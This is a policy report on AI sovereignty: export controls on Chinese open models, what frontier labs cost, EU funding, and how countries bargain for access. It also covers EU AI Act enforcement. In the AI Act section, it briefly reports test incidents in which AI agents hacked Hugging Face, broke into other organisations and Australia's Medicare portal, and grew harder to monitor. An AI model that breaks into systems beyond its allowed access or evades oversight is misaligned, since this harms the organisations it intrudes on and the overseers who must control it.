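The effects may already be visible. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. American companies are also trying harder to stop others from distilling their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts would slow minor updates first, while losing computing power would hit the large training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot denies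 that K3's gains came from distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the combined pressure could widen the gap to nine months.

This weakens a common argument for Chinese open models, that they free a country from US government control. American officials can't switch off models a country already has, but they can delay new ones.

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates,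 cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), suggest that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and that the closest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's and Z.ai's next models may well pass it too.

Beijing does not appear to want to end open releases now. The draft exempts anything already public, and the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for companies that publish new weights. In the meantime, exporters only have to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, did so and completed their releases within a week, according to Chinese state media cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the announcement.

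But officials who grant a licence automatically can also stop granting it, a power they did not have until October. The ministry has also promised easier terms for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). That suggests access could one day depend on a country's relations with Beijing. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) points out that this leaves Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen uncertain about future releases and the terms for using them commercially.

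The companies could also choose to stop publishing weights. Open releases have won Chinese developers users and a reputation abroad, but have cost them revenue, as ChinaTalk notes, because anyone can then sell access to the same model. A company that had caught up with the frontier might decide it no longer needed the publicity.

American developers offer only a partial alternative. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, which gives governments that distrust Chinese models a strong model about six months behind the frontier. But the Manhattan Institute describes such releases as voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. It proposes that Congress exempt the leading laboratories' cooperation on security from antitrust law if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent safety tests. Foreign governments would then know roughly when to expect the next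 model, though Congress could change the schedule without asking them.

Every open model falls another day behind each day until someone publishes better weights. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

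## What it takes to build frontier capacity, and the dependence that remains

A country that relies on open-weight models has to wait for other developers to release new ones. If it trained its own frontier models, it could set its own schedule. But it would have to pay for far more than training, and it would still buy most of the equipment abroad.

### What a frontier model costs

Most published cost estimates cover only the final training run, the one that produces the model people use. Epoch AI's figures, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, show this cost multiplying by about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. At the faster rate, it rises tenfold in less than two years. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and report projections of one to three billion for late 2027. These last figures are rougher and rest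 partly on a consultancy's estimates.

Such estimates spread the cost of the chips over their working life and count only the share a training run uses, but the developer still has to buy or rent the whole cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive.

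The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, and serving free users took at most $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $12 billion a year on these three uses, and a final run costing $300 million, for example, would be 2.5 per cent of that. Anthropic doesn't publish a finer split, but Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024.

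Much of the rest is spent on experiments to decide what the final run should be. Researchers try new designs and data mixes on small models, drop most of them, and test the promising ones at larger sizes. Post-training has also become much more expensive. Leicht adds the newer cost of running the laboratory's own AI agents, which now write much of the code for the next model. He therefore considers the well-known figures of a few million dollars for a Chinese model's final run badly misleading, even where they are correct. The South Korean model described earlier, which is well below the frontier, shows how low such a figure can be. Its run used at most 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost between five and eight million dollars at a rental price of two or three dollars per chip-hour.

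Staff are the other large expense. Woodward and Rogoyski put chips at half to two thirds of development costs and researchers at a quarter to a half. Anthropic's 2025 accounts are roughly in line with the chip estimate. The company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

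Anthropic can now pay for much of this from sales, which reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A new public laboratory would have no such income for years, so taxpayers would have to pay nearly all the costs.

### A plan for $500 billion

Leicht has estimated what it would cost a coalition of democracies to reach the frontier in four years. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia might join on short notice, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would, because they depend on the United States for security.

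| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, regions and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
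| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The chips would be Nvidia Blackwells or similar and would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The staff would be perhaps seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others. Many would have to come from American laboratories, because they would bring unpublished techniques. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and warns that it may soon stop working because the laboratories increasingly keep each team's knowledge separate. The $80 billion would go on things like cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres. He describes it as a package of bribes that governments could defend as ordinary spending.

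He admits that he is no expert on chips and claims only the right order of magnitude. Some of his items look wrong. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the $3 billion he allows for electricity would power 5 gigawatts for only about a year. He budgets $10 billion for 150 researchers over four years, but at the $5–8 million a year he proposes for each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion. These errors are small beside the total of $125 billion a year, which is plausible. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic will use part of that capacity to serve customers, which the coalition would hardly need to do at first.

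Leicht expects that, if everything went well, the coalition would have a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the data centres opened, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. The frontier model would help only "for about three months", after which the coalition would need a better one.

### What Europe has funded so far

On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order against Anthropic, the European Commission announced that the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, had won a competition it opened in February. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters for all 24 official EU languages. The Commission says the model will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

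EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's public supercomputers, promised the winner up to 2.5 per cent of their total computing capacity for one year, which equals the whole network for nine days. Domyn also has 5,760 Blackwell chips of its own, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026). Even if each does the work of two or three H100s, Domyn has only about one per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The planned model is also below frontier size. SK Telecom's model is already larger, and Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters.

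The second project, the European Future AI Initiative, is newer. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will create a non-profit laboratory that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The French presidency values the first phase at just over €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, part of a German retail group. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

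At the early December exchange rate, Leicht's plan would cost about 460 times as much as the laboratory. Anthropic spent as much on computing every three weeks in the first half of 2026.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Compared with Leicht's 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven planned EU "gigafactories" | about €30 billion | about 700,000 | 1 for every 4 |
| Mistral's new Paris data centre | $830 million in loans | 13,800 | 1 for every 220 |
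| European Future AI laboratory | just over €1 billion | about 11,400 | 1 for every 260 |
| EUROPA (Domyn's own cluster only) | not comparable | 5,760 | 1 for every 520 |

The figures for Mistral come from *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter article on the EUROPA award. The gigafactories are very large data centres that researchers and companies across Europe would share. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* gives their number and budget. The chip count is based on about 100,000 per site, the size Woodward and Rogoyski report for an earlier version of the plan. All seven sites together would have little more computing hardware than xAI's Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000 chips. Their budget suggests that Leicht's price per chip may be about double what it should be. At the gigafactories' price, his whole plan would cost about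 $350 billion, still more than 300 times the new laboratory's budget.

The laboratory's founders want to study new methods of learning, simulation, tools for science and models that predict how physical scenes change, rather than build a rival to Claude or GPT. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that a non-profit laboratory can try approaches that companies neglect because they have to release products quickly. Leicht thinks such bets are reasonable as part of a wider plan but unlikely to replace it, since a company with far more computing power would probably find a better approach first. The proposed computing time is still generous by the standard of national models, enough each year for about 37 pre-training runs like SK Telecom's.

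### Where a foreign government could still interfere

Even a coalition with $500 billion would have to spend most of it on American technology, and Washington could easily restrict chip exports. Leicht points out that the legal powers exist, that supply runs through one American company, Nvidia, and that American customers would buy whatever the coalition could not. He thinks Nvidia might persuade the administration to allow the sales, but perhaps only until the project began to succeed. Buying from Nvidia's main rival, AMD, would not help much, because it is also American. Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that the EU's next large AI supercomputer, which costs €387.8 million, will use only AMD processors.

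A chip embargo would work slowly, however. The coalition could keep using the chips it had already installed and the models it had already trained, but would fall behind as better chips came out. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models within hours. A country that trained its own model would still be exposed to American decisions, but it would have a year or two to respond rather than hours.

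Europe has a strong position further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, so American chip companies depend on Europe too. This helps Europe bargain, but it doesn't supply Europe with chips, because the factories that make them are mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there would stop supplies to everyone. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens committed in December to creating large chip design centres, but these are for chips used in cars, aircraft and robots, not for training frontier models.

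Rented computing power is easier to cut off than installed chips. The American rule of November, which requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, shows how Washington could cut off a coalition's rented computing power too. A country can avoid this risk by building its own data centres, but many do so with an American partner. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 per cent of the national projects in the CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, and that four fifths of these partners are American. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves the dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

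The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this approach. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has an agreement with Washington for a 5-gigawatt campus, about as much power as Leicht's plan requires. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It has the money and electricity and has trained its own Falcon models, but the chips and much of the expertise are still American.

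A laboratory trying to catch up with the leading AI companies also needs those companies' AI agents. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and that its competitors may do the same. An order like the one in June could suddenly cut off access to these agents while the laboratory has none of its own good enough to replace them.

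Investors can make demands as well. The EU announced in 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) shows that €150 billion of this was a five-year pledge from private international investors, including the American firms Blackstone and KKR, and that the pledge came with explicit conditions. Warso suspects that much of the money would have come anyway, which would mean that Europe gave investors influence over its AI policy and got little in return. The Emirati company G42 is also an investor in Domyn, which leads the EU's flagship project.

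Finally, a foreign buyer can acquire a country's AI company. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, which Germany had tried to protect during the negotiations over the AI Act. German law still applies to the German offices, but the owner answers first to Canada. *Sovereign Compute* argues that private investors will always want to sell eventually and that a public commitment to independence can't stop them. That is too strong, because a government can buy shares or block a takeover, and the European Commission is working on a fund that could invest in AI companies. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official, treats the sale as useful consolidation, since neither company was keeping up with the Americans alone.

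### A weaker model in reserve

The essay mainly argues for a national model that doesn't try to reach the frontier. The essay accepts that countries need frontier models for defence and for industries where a small lead grows quickly, and that they should get them from the United States for as long as they can. But Washington can restrict access by degrees, for instance by giving some customers slower service or a smaller allowance. The essay predicts that open-weight models will be unreliable too. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private partly because the model had crossed the company's internal safety thresholds, and Alibaba released its latest Qwen models without weights. The remaining option is a state-backed laboratory that improves on the best open models and keeps an "always-on fallback" ready.

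Such a laboratory could be useful before any emergency. Companies and intelligence services could build specialised systems on its model, and American suppliers would have less power to raise prices if their customers had a decent alternative. A state and its industries could share the cost, as in Japan's programme, backed by SoftBank, Sony and Honda.

The essay supports this with South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a large steelworks because the country had little iron ore, little capital and a very efficient competitor in nearby Japan. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling the company, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer. The example shows that a country can create an advantage it does not start with. But a steelworks stays useful for decades, while a model can be out of date within a year. POSCO also had no free competitors, whereas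 anyone can download some AI models for free. And POSCO is a famous success, better known than the many state projects that failed.

In 2023, when people in London were talking about a "BritGPT", the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce considered whether to build a national model. It concluded that this would not be a good use of taxpayers' money, according to an essay by someone who served on it, and the taskforce became AISI instead. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and training specialists would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year. The decision looks sound, given how much attention developers have given AISI's findings.

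Leicht sees no strategic reason for a country to build a weaker model as a fallback, though he would welcome private companies that built one. If Washington withholds the best models and they are decisive, he argues, a weaker one will not protect anyone. If Washington allows access, a country can buy better models from abroad.

This leaves out the cases in between, such as a partial or temporary restriction. A hospital system that lost its American models for six months would benefit greatly from a national model, even one a year behind. But the events of June 2026 show that a national model may be useful in few of these cases. Users still had older and rival American models, so few would have needed a national one. Even if all American models had become unavailable, a country could have used open weights it had already stored.

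A national laboratory lets a country keep improving a model after open releases stop, and know what went into it. Much of this depends on having a team that has trained large models before. Keeping such a team is becoming cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

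### What Galileo does and does not prove

Europe built Galileo because it doubted American guarantees about GPS. Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They think American promises about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because the models come from private companies that also owe duties to their shareholders and creditors.

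The comparison helps explain why a government might pay for independence from a friendly country, but it is less useful for judging whether the attempt would succeed. Leicht's plan would cost at least five times as much as the three satellite systems together. A navigation satellite also does the same job for a decade or more, and a ship that can fix its position to within a few metres gains little from a better signal. By contrast, a bank that defends itself with last year's AI model may be vulnerable to attackers who have this year's.

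Galileo also needed foreign help, because Europe launched some of the satellites on Russian and American rockets. But the launch companies had no hold over the satellites once they were in orbit, whereas an AI laboratory has to go back to its chip suppliers for every new generation. Galileo is also useful while GPS is working, because phones combine signals from both to get a more accurate position. A national model a year behind an American one would add much less while the American one was still available.

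The Galileo precedent fits the reserve model better than it fits Leicht's project, because Galileo only had to be good enough to use if GPS failed, not better than GPS.

### How members would share a laboratory

Galileo was a joint project, and a European frontier laboratory would almost certainly have to be one too. Its members would need to agree on values, safety and access, and some of these would be easier to divide among them than others.

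Differences over values are probably the easiest for members of a joint laboratory to handle. Dutch and Polish ministers are unlikely to agree on how a model should discuss abortion, but the laboratory could pre-train one model and let each country do its own post-training at a small fraction of the cost. Members would still have to agree on the pre-training data, and therefore on the attitudes a model picks up from it.

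Countries that share a laboratory could not each make their own decisions about safety. If one member publishes the weights, criminals everywhere get them, including in the countries that voted against it. The members therefore need a common rule for what the laboratory tests and when it may release a model. Suppose seven members have one vote each and four votes decide. If each of the other six is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote changes the result in 20 of the 64 possible cases, or 31 per cent of the time. A veto would let every member stop a release it considered dangerous, but also let any member hold up the whole project.

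Members' access to the model depends on where it is kept. If the laboratory runs it centrally, the country that hosts the data centre has legal authority over it and could cut off its partners, much as the American government cut off foreigners in June. If every member keeps a copy of the weights, no member can cut off the others, but thieves have more places to steal from, and the weights are only as secure as the least careful member keeps them.

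Leicht proposes to spread the laboratory over several cities, partly so that no single country has too much power over it. A small group of leading researchers would run it like a company. Each member country would appoint a senior politician, whom he calls a "czar", to explain the project to the government and tell the project what the government's firm limits are. Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access, but not full voting rights. Leicht keeps the czars away from technical work because he fears that bureaucracy would slow it down. The better this separation worked, the less say any minister would have over the model itself.

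The European Future AI Initiative puts even more distance between governments and the research. According to Libnanews, the member states will form a consortium to pool their computing power, and the consortium will be a shareholder in the laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and first priorities. A Polish minister who disliked a project would have to persuade the other governments in the consortium, which would then have to persuade the laboratory. The founders have not yet settled the licences for the laboratory's models, so it is unclear who may use them.

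They also hope the research will lead to new companies. Once private investors own such a company, the members that paid for its research no longer make decisions about it together. The country where it is based can regulate it, but the other members are in much the same position as before.

That is the main reason a share in a joint laboratory gives a country less say than having its own frontier developer. Howard Lutnick did not need a partner's consent when he restricted Anthropic's models, because American law gave his department authority over the company. A member of a joint laboratory has only the rights in its founding agreement, unless the laboratory is on its territory. *Against Comparative Advantage* therefore recommends starting with national laboratories that cooperate informally and might merge later, since members would otherwise argue at length over who gets what. But few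 countries could afford a national laboratory anywhere near the frontier.

A joint project also has to survive attempts to break it up. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave. He would make the members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take any of it back.

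## How countries bargain for influence without a frontier model

Most countries will neither train a frontier model nor own a share in one, so they have to bargain with the governments and companies that do. For leverage, Europe has a large market, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment that AI chips depend on, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. It is less clear what they have gained from this leverage so far.

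### Hubs and chokepoints

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can use a global network to coerce other countries. Newcomers to a network tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic and become hard to leave. A government with legal authority over a hub can then cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from the traffic. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch every inmate.

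The government also needs authority under its own law to use the hub in this way. The United States and its allies could both collect information from the messaging system that banks use for international payments and cut countries off from it. With the internet, the American government could make companies hand over information, but it had no legal means of making them cut other countries off.

Countries that fear such pressure look for ways to avoid it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that supported international trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless so that it would not depend on British cables.

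Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They see the American order of June 2026 as a chokepoint closing, and they expect repeated coercion to speed up the search for alternatives. The panopticon effect could matter too, because a closed model's developer receives the questions a foreign ministry asks and the code a foreign company wants checked, and its home government may be able to demand them. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both dangers.

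The comparison with banking is imperfect because a bank cannot easily leave a messaging system that all the other banks use, whereas a business can replace Claude with GPT fairly quickly. Farrell and Newman also doubt that their theory applies to commodities that many suppliers sell without any network, and open-weight models come close to fitting that description. American power over AI therefore comes more from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all being subject to the same government than from any one company's hold on its customers.

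### What a fallback is worth

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain "a bargaining advantage". The size of that advantage depends on each side's fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds, provided the two sides can divide the gains freely.

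Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to a frontier model is worth 10 to a user state and that the deal is worth 4 to the producer through sales and influence. The two sides then have 14 to divide. If neither has a fallback, each should end up with 7, so the user state has to give up 3 of its 10. It might promise to buy American chips or drop a regulation.

Now suppose the user state can run an open-weight model that is worth 6 to it. The deal adds only 8 to what the two sides would have anyway, and each gets 4 of that. The user state ends up with 10, which is the full value of access, so it concedes nothing. Having the open-weight model as a fallback gets it better terms, even if it never uses the model.

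| Change to the example | User state's fallback | Deal's worth to producer | Producer's fallback | User state concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| An open-weight model is available | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The user state is a bigger market | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| The user state can withhold supplies | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Withholding them hurts both sides equally | −2 | 4 | −2 | 3 |

The last two rows show the limits of threats. A state that can do 2 units of harm to the producer improves its terms by 1, but it gains nothing if carrying out the threat would harm the state just as much. An open-weight fallback loses value as the frontier advances, and nobody has to publish a better model.

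The calculation also assumes a negotiation, and in June 2026 there was none. The American commerce secretary was dealing with an American company over a jailbreak and asked allied governments for nothing, so they could not have kept their access by making concessions. President Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, but there were no talks in which he could press the complaint. A fallback would still have limited the damage. In the example, a state with an open-weight model worth 6 loses 4 when access stops, while a state without one loses all 10.

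The example also treats a company and its government as a single producer. Anthropic loses money when foreign customers lose access, but the Commerce Department does not. A country can therefore have strong leverage over the company but little over Washington.

### The European market and the AI Act

The EU has made the most ambitious attempt to use access to its market to influence foreign developers. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. These companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. These makers must also notify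 the European Commission of their most advanced models, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it relied on a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it. The EU thus had commitments, backed by law, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before President Trump got those companies to sign his own safety accord in September 2026.

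The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

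The first hard case concerns the summer's test incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

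The European Commission had replies from OpenAI and Anthropic by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

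The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from regulating testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during a test, but argued that they do once the model gets out and affects the EU market. The courts may have to decide, and if they side with the companies, the EU will have a say over the models it buys but little over what happens in the laboratory, where several of this year's incidents began.

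So far the Act has led to signatures, documents and answers, but no fines against model developers and no publicly known changes to frontier models. But the Commission can legally demand information that the Australian government had no right to when OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal.

The Commission has to be careful about going further. A fine of 3 per cent would cost Anthropic just under $1 billion at its sales rate for the first half of 2026, which is unpleasant but affordable. Restricting a model would hurt the developer more, but it would also take the model away from European users. The AI Office is also short of expertise. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Commission figures reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has skilled testers but no power to demand a model.

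The size of the European market gives Brussels influence over Anthropic and OpenAI, but the American government can respond with tariffs or export controls, whether or not the companies comply. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Soares reports, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission said in July that European legislation is "not up for negotiation", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted. Formal proceedings against two of the most important American AI companies would test that position.

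### Chip-making equipment and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House describes this monopoly as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists optics, measuring tools and wafers from Europe, Japan and South Korea as further sources of leverage. South Korea is also a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. If the countries stopped selling these goods, American companies would have great trouble making new AI chips.

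There is little evidence that any of these countries has turned this into a say over AI models. The Netherlands lost access to Fable on 12 June 2026 even though it is home to ASML. When the Commerce Department exempted some organisations from the controls on Mythos two weeks later, all of them were American.

The threat is hard to use. Chip factories would keep running the machines they already have, so stopping new sales would take time to have an effect. ASML would also lose its customers, and Europe would eventually run short of chips, much as in the last row of the table. The Dutch government does not fully control ASML's exports either, because American export rules apply to some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Withholding memory would work faster, because every new batch of AI chips needs it, but South Korea depends on the United States for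 its defence.

A country may also lose this leverage by using it once. A memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment warns that such leverage could be a "depreciating asset", since buyers who have been threatened will look for other suppliers. Brookings advises against using these positions for pressure at all and would rather treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to hold back. If mutual dependence does restrain both sides, the effect is almost impossible to observe. For example, nobody can show whether Washington would have treated Europe worse if ASML had been American.

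### Hosting data centres

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country that used its leverage to gain something. It had capital, energy and a useful location to offer, and Chatham House credits it with negotiating "substantial concessions" in return. It became the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models, subject to American conditions.

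This secured the Emirates a supply of chips and models, but it did not exempt them from the June order or give them a say in who may use the chips and models. They were still asking for that say in July 2026.

A host country's bargaining position changes over time. Before construction, the company can choose another country. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* mentions both Norway and the Gulf as places to run models for foreign customers. Once the buildings and power lines exist, the company can't move them, so the host can ask for more. But the chips go out of date within a few years, and the host then needs American permission to get new ones.

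Few countries can copy the Emirates. The Stanford and Carnegie memo suggests that Brazil could offer energy and India could offer data, but says it is unclear what leverage a state has if it has nothing the United States wants. Such a state is in the first row of the table, unless open-weight models give it a fallback.

### Pax Silica and guaranteed access

The US-led Pax Silica initiative aims to tie these assets together in secure supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and chips to data centres and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed European participation, but the EU joined in late June.

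The EU signed while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, and there is no published evidence that it got an exemption in return. The restrictions ended days later, after Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards. European governments may have had other good reasons to sign, such as protection against Chinese pressure over minerals.

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would make membership in Pax Silica more demanding. According to Brookings, the letter describes signing as a commitment that governments cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both. But the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project that has no connection with China, such as one between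 Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

In the bargaining example, an exclusivity clause of this kind weakens the user state's fallback. A country that gave up an alternative worth 6 to join would go from conceding nothing to conceding 3 in its next negotiation. It would make sense for the country to ask for a firm guarantee of access before joining.

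Nobody has yet designed a guarantee that governments trust. The Stanford and Carnegie memo considers an exchange in which the United States guarantees another country access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. It found that many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that warnings of catastrophe do little to persuade countries more worried about jobs and development. It also found that without trust, a promise is worth less than the ability to retaliate if the other side breaks it.

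Leicht would start with framework agreements between governments and developers that cover three dangers. A supplier may raise its prices, which a country can resist if its systems let it switch to another model. It may cut back deliveries when computing power is scarce, in which case buying from data centres in several countries helps. Or access may stop completely, and for this Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier that close allies keep as a shared reserve. He suggests Mistral for that role. He is more favourable to weaker models here than in *The Moonshot*, though he still warns governments not to shield such companies from competition. The closest thing to the agreements he wants is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

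Several countries could also negotiate together, as Chatham House proposes. A group gets better terms because it can pay for a fallback that no member could afford alone, and because the producer finds it harder to isolate a single member. Size alone may not improve the terms. If ten identical states in the example negotiated together, the value of access and the producer's gain would both be ten times as large, and each state would still concede 3.

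### Who takes part in diplomacy

The two governments with authority over frontier developers have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

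On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign, and Google and Meta are not on the list. The text published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

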